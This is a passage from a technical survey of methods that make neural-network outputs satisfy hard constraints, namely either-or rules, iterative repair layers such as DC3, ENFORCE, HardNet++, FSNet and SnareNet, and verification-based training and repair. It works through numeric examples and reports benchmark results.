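and returns y₁ + y₂. Setting λ₁ = 1 selects the first interval and λ₂ = 1 the second, but nothing in the programme forbids a mixture.

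At ŷ = 5, the two pieces tie, with lowest points at (3, 2) and (7, 2). The edge between these points is flat, so every y from 3 to 7 is optimal. The programme can therefore return an infeasible value, such as 5 when both weights are ½, so the guarantee depends on the solver. Every corner of the hull is a corner of one of the original pieces, so a solver that returns a corner solution, such as the simplex method, gives 3 or 7. An interior-point solver may stop between 3 and 7 unless it finishes with crossover, a step that moves to a corner.

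Exact ties are rare, but near-ties can cause the same problem. At ŷ = 5.00001, the only optimum is 7, but the objective at every point from 3 to 7 is within 0.00002 of the best value. A solver with a tolerance looser than that can still stop in the gap.

### Combining several rules

The same set can come from two rules, "y ≤ 3 or y ≥ 6" and "y ≤ 4 or y ≥ 7". There are two ways to build the hull. The exact method uses the DNF. It first intersects each alternative in one rule with each alternative in the other, which leaves [0, 3] and [7, 10] because the other two combinations are empty, and then takes the hull of their union. The second method, which takes less computation, uses the CNF and intersects the separate hulls of the two rules.

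The low-compute relaxation can fail with any solver. At ŷ = 5, in (y, η) coordinates, the first rule's hull has a lower edge from (3, 2) to (6, 1), and the second rule's has one from (4, 1) to (7, 2). The lowest point in both hulls is where these edges cross, at y = 5 and η = 4/3. The layer therefore returns 5, which breaks both rules.

The exact version's guarantee requires a linear programme that grows exponentially with the number of active rules. In a stress test with ten active rules of two alternatives each, the programme had 7,174 variables and took 0.92 seconds, while the CNF version had 143 variables and took 0.008 seconds. With five active rules, the exact version took 0.013 seconds. Inactive rules and empty combinations add nothing to the programme, so its size and running time depend on how many rules apply to the same input. A designer can expand only some of the rules exactly,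 but then the guarantee no longer covers all of them.

Training needs one more approximation, because the true gradient is zero wherever the output is stuck at 3 or 7. *DisjunctiveNet* computes the output with the linear programme but takes the gradient from a version with an added quadratic term, whose solution changes gradually. This surrogate gradient may not point towards a lower loss, but the output stays feasible because it still comes from the linear programme.

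### Cooling control and cell classification

The first test used a simulated cooling system, where a network set a fan, a chiller and a pump under seven either-or rules. For example, in hot weather the chiller had to run at 0.45 or more, or the fan at 0.75 or more. The exact version satisfied every rule on both ordinary test data and data with more extreme conditions. The CNF version satisfied fewer, especially in extreme conditions, but expanding just a few of its rules closed most of the gap. The exact version took 29 milliseconds per input and the CNF version took 25.

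Both versions also had much lower prediction errors than the plain and penalised networks, but this comparison is less convincing. The plain network trained for five epochs in batches of 256, which is about five weight updates for a training set of 250 examples. The networks with the layer started from the plain network's weights and trained for another epoch with one example per update, so they had 250 more updates. The correct answers also came from an optimiser that obeyed the same rules.

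The second test was to classify blood cells into eight types from the activity of 1,838 genes. If certain marker genes were active enough, at least one of the associated cell types had to receive a minimum probability. The table shows averages over three runs, and its count of satisfied rules leaves out cells whose rules contradicted each other.

| Training cells | F1, plain | F1, CNF | F1, DNF | Rules satisfied, plain | Rules satisfied, CNF | Rules satisfied, DNF |
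|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 11% | 71% | 91% |
| 117 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 49% | 85% | 95% |
| 469 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 74% | 86% | 88% |

The rules seem to raise F1 scores when there is very little data and lower them slightly when there is more, but these differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The exact version never reached 100 per cent rule satisfaction in these results, although the abstract describes satisfaction as perfect. A baseline that picked a feasible alternative at random scored 98 per cent, so part of the shortfall may come from how the test counted violations. The rest could come from a solver that did not return corner solutions.

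### Using an exact solver

A network can also pass its raw output to a solver that handles either-or rules directly. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) describes an early example, NESTER, which sends the network's outputs to a constraint program and can still train the whole system by gradient descent.

Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, compared several approaches on artificial tasks with adjustable rules. Their solver finds the nearest output that satisfies the rules, measured by the number of flipped labels or the total change in values. Applying it after training gave better results than differentiable correction layers that rely on heuristics. On tasks with yes-or-no outputs, a network that predicted the labels one after another, without being given the rules, had the best accuracy and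 almost no violations. This may be enough when occasional violations are acceptable, but only the solver guarantees that every output satisfies the rules.

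## Repairing outputs step by step under smooth nonlinear constraints

The layers for either-or rules need every piece of the allowed set to have flat sides. The region outside a round obstacle doesn't, and neither does the set of solutions to the AC power-flow equations. But these constraints are smooth, so a layer can measure how badly the raw output violates them, use the slopes of the constraint functions to find a direction that reduces the violation, take a step and repeat. This method can be applied to almost any smooth constraint, but the steps can end at an infeasible output.

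### DC3: completion and gradient steps

DC3, from 2021, is the usual baseline for later methods. The network predicts some of the outputs, and DC3 solves the equality constraints for the rest. It then repairs inequality violations step by step. Each step changes the predicted outputs in the direction that most quickly reduces the sum of squared violations, and adjusts the solved-for outputs so that the whole output moves along the surface where the equalities hold.

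Suppose a heater with voltage y₁ and current y₂ must draw a power of y₁y₂ = 4, and y₂ must not exceed 3. If the network predicts y₁ = 1, completion gives y₂ = 4, which is 1 too high. The squared violation, (4/y₁ − 3)², has slope −8 at y₁ = 1, so a gradient step of size 0.02 raises y₁ to 1.16 and lowers y₂ to 3.36. Because y₂ moves along the tangent to the curve y₁y₂ = 4 rather than the curve itself, the power falls to 3.90. Solving for y₂ again would restore the power to 4, a correction that linear equalities don't need because moving along the tangent keeps them satisfied.

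Donti and colleagues guarantee convergence of the correction only for linear constraints. For other constraints, they rely on starting close to the feasible set, so their training loss penalizes any remaining violation. When they removed this penalty on a problem with affine constraints, the largest inequality violation averaged 23.8 instead of 0.00, because ten correction steps could not repair the outputs the backbone had learned to produce.

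Their nonconvex test was AC optimal power flow on a 57-node grid, with five correction steps. DC3 took 0.089 seconds for 100 test cases, while the conventional solver PYPOWER would take 0.949 seconds even if it solved them all in parallel. DC3's average violations rounded to 0.00, which doesn't rule out small violations in individual cases. In 97 cases its cost was on average 0.22 per cent above the solver's. In the other three it was up to 5.5 per cent below, which Donti and colleagues attribute to slight violations.

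### ENFORCE: projecting onto a linear approximation

ENFORCE adjusts all the outputs together. At each step, it replaces the equality constraints c(y) = 0 with their linear approximation at the current output and projects onto that:

y_new = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹c(y)

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the constraint functions with respect to the output. This is the projection formula for affine equalities, with J in place of A and c(y) in place of Ay − b.

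In the heater example, a raw output of (2, 3) gives a power of 6. The Jacobian of y₁y₂ − 4 at this point is [3, 2], and the first step gives about (1.54, 2.69), with a power of 4.14. The second step gives about (1.50, 2.67), with a power of 4.0009.

Lastrucci and Schweidtmann prove that the violation tends to zero if the raw output is close enough to a feasible point where the rows of J are linearly independent. How close it must be depends on the constraints, and the proof doesn't give a distance that a user could check in advance. The program stops when the violation is below the tolerance or after a maximum number of steps. It can measure the violation by its maximum or its mean, but a small mean does not rule out a large violation of one constraint.

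The current version also handles inequalities. It gives each inequality g(y) ≤ 0 an extra variable λ and replaces it with the equation

√(λ² + g²) + g − λ = 0

which holds exactly when g ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0 and at least one of them is zero. For example, g = −3 and λ = 0 satisfy the equation, but with g = 1 and λ = 0 the left side is 2. The program adds a tiny constant under the root to avoid numerical trouble at zero.

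In the largest test of ENFORCE with nonlinear constraints, the network had to choose 200 variables subject to 150 quadratic equations. All 833 test outputs met the tolerance, and the average objective was within 6 per cent of that of the solver IPOPT. The batch took 0.14 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds for IPOPT, assuming it had 833 processors. A network trained with a penalty instead violated the constraints by as much as 79. A smaller test, on blending feed streams that contain sulphur, had both nonlinear equations and inequalities. ENFORCE kept every violation below 10⁻⁷, while an unconstrained network's violations reached 7.4.

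### Why undamped steps can fail

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues point out that repeatedly linearising the inequalities and applying HardNet-Aff's formula can fail, because HardNet-Aff keeps the value of every satisfied constraint fixed.

Suppose the output must lie in the unit disc, y₁² + y₂² ≤ 1, and must also satisfy y₁ ≤ 3. The raw output (2, 1) satisfies the second constraint, so HardNet-Aff keeps y₁ at 2 and changes only y₂. It can't reach the disc this way, because no point of the disc has y₁ = 2. The first step moves the output to (2, −1), the second moves it back to (2, 1), and this repeats forever. Every point of the disc already satisfies y₁ ≤ 3, but the steps would converge if that constraint were removed.

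HardNet++ solves this by adding a damping term ε to the formula:

y_new = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r(y)

The residual r(y) has one entry per constraint, which is zero if the constraint holds, positive if the constraint's value is above its upper bound, and negative if the value is below its lower bound. With ε = 1, the first step from (2, 1) goes to about (1.38, 0.38). After three steps the output is about (1.02, 0.20), and the violation has fallen from 4 to 0.09.

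Damping makes keeping the values of satisfied constraints a preference rather than a requirement. It also makes the matrix invertible when there are more constraints than outputs, and shortens steps that would otherwise leave the region where the linear approximation is accurate. The Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a standard method for nonlinear least squares, uses a similar formula but ignores satisfied inequalities. HardNet++ includes them so that a step is less likely to violate them.

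### HardNet++ on the vehicle and obstacle

The vehicle's constraint |y| ≥ 1 has a kink at zero, but y² ≥ 1 describes the same set with a smooth function. Its Jacobian is 2y. With ε = 1 and |y| < 1, the update becomes

y_new = y + 2y(1 − y²)/(4y² + 1)

From 0.5, the outputs are 0.875, 0.976 and 0.995. Later steps each cut the remaining distance to about a fifth, so the output approaches 1 without reaching it. From −0.5, the outputs are the same with negative signs, and the vehicle passes on the left.

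At exactly 0, the Jacobian is zero, so HardNet++ leaves the output unchanged and the vehicle hits the blockage. Projection could still pick a side there, even though the nearest points on the two sides are equally close. A small offset from 0 is enough to avoid this, since an output starting at 0.01 roughly triples in each of the first few steps.

Other traps are harder to escape. Suppose the road runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so only the left side is open. Starting from 0.4, HardNet++ moves the output to 0.65, 0.81 and 0.86, then converges to about 0.885. There the vehicle is 0.38 metres off the road and still hits the blockage. The output stops there because the pull to the right, away from the blockage, exactly balances the pull to the left, back onto the road. A nudge doesn't help, because the output returns to the same point. Starting from −0.1 instead leads to a feasible output near −1.

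### What the convergence theorem assumes

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues measure the total violation by V(y) = ½‖r(y)‖². They prove that V shrinks by at least a constant factor per step under three conditions, provided that a feasible output exists and the damping is large enough:

- **Smooth violation.** The slope of V changes at a limited rate L, and the damping must exceed L/2.
- **The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.** V must be steep wherever it is large. For some fixed μ > 0, ½‖∇V‖² ≥ μV at every output.
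- **Bounded slopes.** The constraint functions do not become arbitrarily steep.

For the vehicle, L is 4, so the theorem requires damping above 2, although 1 was enough in the example. Between −1 and 1, V = ½(1 − y²)² and its slope is −2y(1 − y²), so the second condition requires μ ≤ 4y². Starting from y = 0.5, the outputs stay between 0.5 and 1, so μ = 1 satisfies the condition. With a damping of 3, the theorem guarantees that V falls by at least 20 per cent per step, and the first step halves it. But at y = 0, 4y² = 0, so no positive μ satisfies the condition.

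The other two conditions usually hold if the outputs stay in a bounded region. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition matters most because it rules out infeasible outputs where V is flat. HardNet++ stops changing the output exactly where V is flat, so assuming the condition amounts to assuming that the method cannot stall at an infeasible output. The condition holds, for example, if the Jacobian rows of the violated constraints and equalities stay linearly independent by a fixed margin at every infeasible output. Proving this for a real system may be as hard as proving convergence directly.

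For some sets, the condition cannot hold everywhere, however the designer writes the constraint. Any smooth violation measure for the vehicle is zero at −1 and 1 and positive in between, so it has a maximum between them, where its slope is zero. The same is true of the round obstacle, because if all the conditions held for every raw output, the limit of the iteration would be a continuous layer of the kind that the no-retraction theorem rules out.

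The guarantee can still hold for raw outputs close to the feasible set, much as positive reach makes projection continuous there. A designer who relies on this guarantee has to show that the backbone's outputs stay that close to the set.

### HardNet++ on a robot with an obstacle

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues tested HardNet++ on a unicycle robot that plans ten time steps ahead around an elliptical obstacle. The network's 50 output variables are the planned positions, headings and control inputs. They must satisfy 30 equalities for the robot's dynamics and 50 inequalities for the control limits and the obstacle. These constraints restrict the positions directly, so the allowed set is nonconvex, whereas the barrier conditions in an earlier section are affine in the control inputs. The layer used a damping of 0.3 and 500 steps. The table shows results for 100 starting positions, with IPOPT's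 objective value as the reference.

| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess cost | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Largest excess cost | 18% | 122% | 123% |
| Largest violation of the dynamics | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Largest violation of the control limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Largest violation of the obstacle constraint | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ had by far the lowest cost, but even 500 steps left some violations well above the tolerances used in the other experiments. Violating the dynamics also matters for safety, because a planned path that clears the obstacle is less reassuring if the robot's real position can differ from the plan by 0.058 after one time step.

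### FSNet: minimising the violation directly

*FSNet* (Nguyen and Donti, 2025) treats the repair as an ordinary minimisation problem. Starting from the network's prediction, it minimises φ(y), the sum of the squared violations of all equalities and inequalities. The simplest version uses gradient descent. In the vehicle example, gradient descent with a step size of 1/8 moves from 0.5 to 0.688, then 0.869, then 0.975.

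Gradient steps don't require the full Jacobian or a matrix inverse, so each step takes little computation even when there are many constraints. But FSNet needs more steps, and training has to store them to compute gradients. Nguyen and Donti limit this storage by tracking gradients through only some of the steps. They prove that the resulting error in the training gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of repair steps. The training loss also includes the squared distance between the raw and repaired outputs, which encourages predictions that need little repair.

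The convergence theorem again assumes smoothness and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Since φ is twice V, FSNet can get stuck at the same points as HardNet++. The program stops when either φ or its gradient is small. At y = 0 the gradient is zero, so the program stops immediately and returns an infeasible output. Because φ is a sum of squares, a threshold of 10⁻⁶ on φ also allows a violation of 0.001.

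Nguyen and Donti report that FSNet found feasible solutions within 0.2 per cent of the optimum on convex problems, orders of magnitude faster than conventional solvers. On some nonconvex problems, it found better local solutions than the solvers did.

### SnareNet: relaxing the constraints early in training

An untrained backbone's outputs may be far from feasible, and enforcing the exact constraints from the start can harm training. *SnareNet* (Chu, Boukas and Udell, 2026) therefore begins with looser constraints. The initial slack is large enough to make these outputs feasible, and it shrinks steadily to zero during training. For example, if the limit is y ≤ 1 and the first outputs reach 5, the slack starts at 4. Halfway through the reduction, the layer enforces y ≤ 3.

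Each SnareNet step clips the constraint values to their bounds, then moves the output towards these targets. Sometimes no output can meet all the targets at once, so SnareNet recomputes them after every step. Chu and colleagues give an example with two overlapping discs of radius 1.5, centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The raw output (−1, 0) is at the centre of the first disc but outside the second. Its targets are a distance of 0 from the first centre and 1.5 from the second, which no point satisfies. With a damping of 1, the first step goes to (−0.59, 0), and later steps approach the feasible point (−0.5, 0).

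The difference between the constraint values and their targets is HardNet++'s residual, and the two damped formulas are algebraically equal. So once the slack is zero, SnareNet takes the same steps as HardNet++ and can get trapped at the same points. It differs in its training schedule and in the user-set tolerance at which the steps stop.

The main test used problems with 100 variables, 50 linear equalities and up to 100 convex quadratic inequalities. SnareNet satisfied every constraint to within 0.0001 on all 833 test problems, while DC3's outputs were feasible on about 80 per cent of problems on average. With 50 inequalities, SnareNet took 0.39 seconds for the whole test set, while the solver Gurobi took 29 minutes. The typical gap to Gurobi's objective was 0.026 for SnareNet and 15.9 for DC3.

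On the affine benchmark with the sine objective, SnareNet's typical gap was 0.079, or about 0.7 per cent of the objective. Tightening the tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹² left the gap unchanged and raised the time for all 833 problems from 0.33 to 0.80 seconds. Raising the damping from 0.01 to 10 cut the gap to 0.004 but roughly tripled the time.

The feasible sets in both tests are convex. In a third test, a robot avoids obstacles through barrier conditions that are affine in its control inputs, so the feasible set is convex there too. These results are good evidence of speed and solution quality, but they don't show whether SnareNet works when there are traps.

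### Screening out distant constraints

The matrix calculation in HardNet++ becomes slow when there are many constraints, even though the output may be far from violating most of them. In *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening*, Goertzen, Bae and Azizan (2026) include an inequality in a step only if the output violates or nearly violates it. They always include the equalities.

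For a constraint with two bounds, "close" means within a fraction δ of half the distance between them. If the flow on a power line must stay between −100 and 100 megawatts and δ = 0.1, the step includes that limit only when the flow is above 90 or below −90. With δ = 0, the step leaves out satisfied inequalities, as in Levenberg–Marquardt, and with δ = 1 it includes every inequality with two bounds. Steps take less computation when δ is small, but a step may violate a constraint it left out, which then needs repair later. The method keeps the original convergence guarantee, under the same assumptions, because each step includes every violated constraint.

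The test was AC optimal power flow on a 118-node grid. On average, each step included 21.5 of the 372 flow constraints. The screened version took 6.1 milliseconds per problem with 100 steps, and the original took 34.4 milliseconds with 500 steps, with similar violations and costs. The screened version was 5.6 times as fast but also took a fifth as many steps, so these times don't show how much time screening saved per step.

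When the program processes several inputs together, it uses one list of constraints for the whole batch, including any constraint that matters for at least one input. The repaired output for an input can therefore depend on which other inputs are in the batch. Processing inputs one at a time or turning screening off avoids this when outputs need to be reproducible.

### Tests by other groups

*Only Project Once* (Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge, 2026) compared four of these methods on six artificial problems, with ten training runs for each. SnareNet's outputs were feasible on all six, but its objective values were often worse than the others'. On the simplest problem, where the optimum is 0, SnareNet averaged 0.78 and ENFORCE averaged 0.00. ENFORCE's outputs were feasible on five problems, but it could not run on the sixth, which had more equations than outputs and only one feasible point per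 input. On that problem, FSNet's outputs were feasible only 51 per cent of the time. DC3 failed on several problems because its completion step has no damping.

Aebersold and colleagues also point out that if these methods' repair always succeeds during training, a penalty on the remaining violation is zero and does not push the backbone towards feasible predictions. Their method, PAL, takes only one repair step during training and penalises the violations of the raw output instead. A constraint's penalty weight rises if the constraint is still violated after that step and falls otherwise. At test time, PAL takes up to ten steps. It trained 2.5 times as fast as DC3 on DC3's own power-flow benchmark.

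Zhu and colleagues used FSNet and SnareNet to repair the predictions of an already trained network on convex approximations of optimal power flow. With a tolerance of 0.001, FSNet's outputs were feasible in every case on a 57-node grid, 97 per cent of cases on 118 nodes and only 8.5 per cent on 300 nodes, where it took 3.2 seconds per problem, compared with 0.4 seconds for the conventional solver MOSEK. On a harder approximation of the 118-node problem, SnareNet succeeded in 26 per cent of cases and took a minute per case.

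In these convex problems, V has no infeasible flat points, so the failures must come from slow progress or numerical error. Even without such points, μ can be so small that the guaranteed improvement per step is negligible. These tests may also understate what the methods can do, since neither network had been trained with the repair in place.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in the constraints they accept and in what their convergence proofs assume. PL stands for the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

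| Method | Constraints | Conditions for guaranteed convergence | Output if the repair fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC3 | Equalities that can be solved for some of the outputs, smooth inequalities | Linear constraints | Usually satisfies the equalities closely but breaks some inequalities |
| ENFORCE | Fewer equalities than outputs, any number of inequalities | Start close to a feasible point with independent Jacobian rows | Last output, which may break any constraint |
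| HardNet++ and its screened version | Any number of smooth constraints | Smooth violation, PL, bounded slopes, enough damping | Last output, which may break any constraint |
| FSNet | Any number of smooth constraints | Smooth violation, PL | Last output, which may break any constraint |
| SnareNet | Any number of smooth constraints | Same as HardNet++ once the slack is zero | Last output, which may break any constraint |

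DC3 is a reasonable choice if the equalities matter most and are easy to solve. ENFORCE suits cases where the backbone network is accurate and there are fewer equations than outputs. HardNet++ and SnareNet suit mixed or redundant constraints better. FSNet avoids their matrix calculations, which helps when there are very many constraints.

With any method, the program should evaluate the constraints on the final output, which takes little computation compared with the repair. If the violation exceeds the tolerance, the program can restart the repair from another point. On the road from −1.5 to 0.5, a repair restarted at −0.5 reaches the open side. If the restarts also fail, the system needs a fallback, such as a conventional solver or a command to stop the vehicle.

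## Using verification during training

The repair methods in the previous section run on every call and can still end at an infeasible output. Another approach keeps the architecture unchanged and does the extra work during training. A program computes the reachable set, which contains every output the network can produce from a stated region of inputs, and measures how much this set overlaps the forbidden outputs. Training then changes the weights until the two no longer overlap. This gives a region guarantee, and the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

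### Interval bounds

The simplest way to bound the reachable set is to compute the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose the vehicle that must keep |y| ≥ 1 uses a network with two neurons,

y = ReLU(x + 1.2) − ReLU(x)

and x lies between 0 and 1. The first neuron's output lies between 1.2 and 2.2 and the second's between 0 and 1. Their difference is therefore at least 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 and at most 2.2 − 0 = 2.2. The interval from 0.2 to 2.2 overlaps the forbidden outputs, so the check fails.

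But the network is safe, because both neurons are on throughout the region, so x cancels and the output is always 1.2. Interval arithmetic does not detect this because it treats the two neurons as independent. An output of 0.2 would need x = 0 in the first neuron and x = 1 in the second.

Overestimating the reachable set never makes an unsafe network look safe, because the computed interval contains every real output. If the interval avoids the forbidden set, the real outputs do too. However, the check can reject a safe network, as it does here.

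Splitting the input region makes the bounds tighter. On a piece of width w, the bounds in this example are 1.2 − w and 1.2 + w, so five equal pieces are enough to prove that y ≥ 1. But with ten inputs, five pieces per input would make almost ten million boxes. Bounding each neuron by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers also helps. These bounds account for the shared x and give exactly 1.2 here without splitting, but they too become loose when a neuron can be either on or off within the region.

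### Splitting the region during training

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines such bounds with gradient descent. In its example, a car's network takes an object's approach speed v and direction θ and computes scores for reporting and for ignoring the object. For objects ahead that are stationary or approaching (v from 0 to 5, θ from 0.5 to 2.5), the "report" score must be higher. Interval bounds allow the "ignore" score to exceed it by up to 11.875. The true maximum is 6.375, so the network is unsafe, but by less than the bounds allow. Splitting both input ranges in half lowers the worst bound across the pieces to 9.125.

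For each box, ART computes the worst violation that the bounds allow and adds it to the ordinary training loss. Each round takes a gradient step on the weights and then splits the boxes with the largest violations in half. When the violation is zero in every box, the property provably holds on the whole region. In the example, this happened after 11 rounds, with 76 boxes.

The output condition may combine linear inequalities with "and" and "or", so it can be nonconvex. For "or", ART uses the distance to the nearest alternative. For example, if the vehicle's output is 0.2, the distance is 0.8 to y ≥ 1 and 1.2 to y ≤ −1, so ART uses 0.8.

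The main test used the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 neurons, and earlier work had found safety violations in 36 of the networks. With linear bounds, ART made all 36 provably safe, in about 69 seconds each on average. Without splitting, it succeeded for 94 per cent of them. The original training data were not public, so Lin and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the original networks. In the nine networks that were already safe, training still changed about 4 per cent of answers on average.

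They also tried the more obvious method of finding individual violations with a verifier and adding them to the training data. On eight of the networks, this failed to enforce the properties in most cases. Fixing some points can break others, which *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) calls a "whack-a-mole" problem.

ART does not always succeed either. On a second task, predicting whether two vehicles will collide, it proved 481 of 500 safety properties and then made no further progress. The original network satisfied 328 of the 500, but its accuracy was 99.9 per cent, compared with 96.8 per cent for ART's network.

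### Exact reachable sets with hybrid zonotopes

Chung and Kousik avoid overestimation by computing the reachable set of a ReLU network exactly. They represent sets as hybrid zonotopes, which consist of all points

c + G_c z_c + G_b z_b, with A_c z_c + A_b z_b = b

Each entry of z_c can take any value from −1 to 1, while each entry of z_b must be either −1 or 1. The binary entries let a single formula describe several separate pieces. For example, if two parked cars block the offsets from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, the forbidden set is y = z_c + 2z_b, with no additional equations. Setting z_b = −1 gives the offsets blocked by the left car, and z_b = 1 gives those blocked by the right one.

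A ReLU neuron fits this form because it also has two cases, on and off. Each neuron adds one binary entry, four continuous entries and three equations, so the description of the reachable set grows linearly with the number of neurons. The description is exact as long as the pre-activations stay within a range the user sets in advance.

The overlap between the reachable set and the forbidden set is another hybrid zonotope. It is empty if no values of z_c and z_b satisfy its equations. A solver can check this with a mixed-integer linear program. This problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of binary entries. With 240 neurons there are 2²⁴⁰, or about 10⁷², on/off combinations, although a good solver can usually rule out most without trying each one.

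A yes-or-no test of whether the outputs overlap the forbidden set does not show how to change the weights. Chung and Kousik instead scale the input region by a factor r and find r*, the smallest r at which the outputs touch the forbidden set. If r* is above 1, the region would have to grow before any output became unsafe, so no output from the original region is in the forbidden set. The training loss is 1 − r*.

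For example, suppose the network is f(x) = wx with w = 2, its inputs run from −1 to 1, and outputs from 1.5 to 2.5 are forbidden. The scaled region runs from −r to r, so its outputs run from −2r to 2r. These first reach the forbidden outputs at r* = 0.75, so the loss is 0.25. For any positive w, r* = 1.5/w, so lowering w lowers the loss. At w = 1.2, r* is 1.25 and the network is safe.

In general, r* comes from the mixed-integer program, whose solution may not change when the weights change slightly. To compute a gradient, Chung and Kousik instead let the binary entries take any value between −1 and 1 and solve the resulting linear program with a small smoothing term. This relaxed problem tends to underestimate r*, so the loss computed from it can still be positive when the network is already safe. They therefore run the exact test every five training steps and stop once it succeeds.

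### Run times and tasks

The speed tests used networks with two inputs and two outputs. The inputs ranged over a square, and training had to move the outputs out of another square.

| Hidden neurons | Total time | Time per training step | Time per exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 s | 0.003 s | 0.004 s |
| 60 | 2.8 s | 0.14 s | 0.03 s |
| 120 | 11 s | 1.2 s | 0.1 s |
| 240, one layer | 48 s | 11.9 s | 0.3 s |
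| 240, three layers | 49 s | 11.8 s | 1.4 s |

An earlier method by the same group took 27 minutes with 20 neurons and timed out with 30. In the new method, the exact test was surprisingly fast, and most of the time was spent computing the gradient, which requires inverting large matrices. Doubling the network from 120 to 240 neurons made each training step take ten times as long. At that rate, a step with 1,000 neurons would take more than 20 minutes. These runs trained only on the safety loss, so they don't show how much the method reduces accuracy.

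Two further tasks used nonconvex sets. In the first, a controller had to keep a double integrator inside a nonconvex region forever. It does so if every state in the region leads to a state in the region at the next time step, so the forbidden set is everything outside the region. The controller had only three hidden neurons, but training it took 625 steps and 12.6 seconds and was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

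In the second task, a car had to drift into a parking space between obstacles. Chung and Kousik trained a network to model the car's motion, then trained a policy with 20 hidden neurons in 13.7 seconds. They enlarged the obstacles by the largest model error they observed in samples, so the guarantee for the real car fails if the true error is larger.

The method works only for fully connected ReLU networks, and it cannot be used to determine whether a problem has a solution. If the vehicle has to switch sides within the input region, which no continuous network can do safely, the exact test would never succeed.

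### Solving for the weight change

Provable repair starts from a trained network and solves for a weight change that makes a stated property hold. Sotoudeh and Thakur do this with a linear program for one layer. Let N(x) be the network's current output, Δ the change in the layer's weights and J(x) the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to those weights. The program is

minimise |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … subject to A(N(x) + J(x)Δ) ≤ b at every listed point x

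Here N(x) + J(x)Δ is exactly the new output, because the unchanged copy of the network described earlier decides which neurons are on.

In a simplified version of their example, the network is y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), which gives −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The new outputs must lie between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the two neurons' input weights and Δ₃ is the change in the second neuron's bias, the constraints are

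- −1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₁ ≤ −0.8
- −0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₁ + 1.5Δ₂ + Δ₃ ≤ 0

The smallest solution is Δ₁ = 0.6, Δ₂ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₃ = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

This repair covers only the two listed points. The repaired output is close to −1.6 just below x = 1 and jumps to about −0.47 just above it, where the second neuron activates with a value of 1.13. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, consider such jumps unacceptable in a robot controller. To cover a region, the list must include the corners of every affine piece in that region, as explained in an earlier section.

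Repairs at points and repairs over regions differ greatly in scale. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, so that it correctly classified 752 images that such networks often get wrong. The best repair took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. For two of the ten layers, the program proved that no suitable change existed.

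To test repair over regions, they used an ACAS Xu network with 13,350 parameters. The safety property covers a five-dimensional region, but they could list the network's linear pieces only in two-dimensional slices of it. Repairing ten slices took 21 seconds. Of 5,466 known violations elsewhere in the region, the repair fixed 5,176 and left 290, so the guarantee did not extend beyond the slices. The property also allowed either of two advisories, but a linear program cannot express "or", so they had to require whichever advisory the original network already preferred at each point.

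Mixed-integer programs remove this last restriction. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) changes one layer while also minimising the original training loss, because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. The 2023 version also accepts either-or constraints and keeps the network continuous, but it guarantees the constraints only at the sampled inputs. Tao and Thakur's editing method guarantees constraints over whole regions of inputs, but because it relies on bounds, it can fail to find an edit even when one exists.

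### When the guarantee begins

The methods in this section give no guarantee until a check succeeds or the solver returns a repair, whereas POLICE keeps a network affine on its region at every training step. A robot that learns by trial and error therefore needs some other protection during training. If training stops early, the user has at most a partial result, such as ART's 481 proven properties. Any later change to the weights requires a new check.

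The checking program also has to be correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 13 checking programs entered in this annual competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer, and another entry gave 94.

### How far verification scales

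Exact and approximate methods run into different limits as networks grow. Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network twice, but they usually loosen with every layer, so the region needs more splitting. Exact methods stay tight but may have to consider exponentially many combinations of neurons. The best programs in the competition combine the two by first computing linear bounds on a graphics processor, then splitting the problem into cases only where the bounds are inconclusive.

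The networks in the competition ranged from the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The image problems involve only checking whether small changes to one particular picture can change the answer. Proving a property for all the states of a controlled system is a different task, and its benchmark had only two to six state variables.

Even small regions can be too hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test on six image classifiers that had been trained specifically to make verification easier. With 1,000 seconds per check, the verification program α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 checks undecided, including 6.6 per cent of those for one network and 14.3 per cent for a wider version of it. It proved the narrower network robust on 66 per cent of images and the wider one on 60 per cent, but there were too many undecided cases to tell which is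 more robust. They call complete verification "a major computational bottleneck" for this kind of training.

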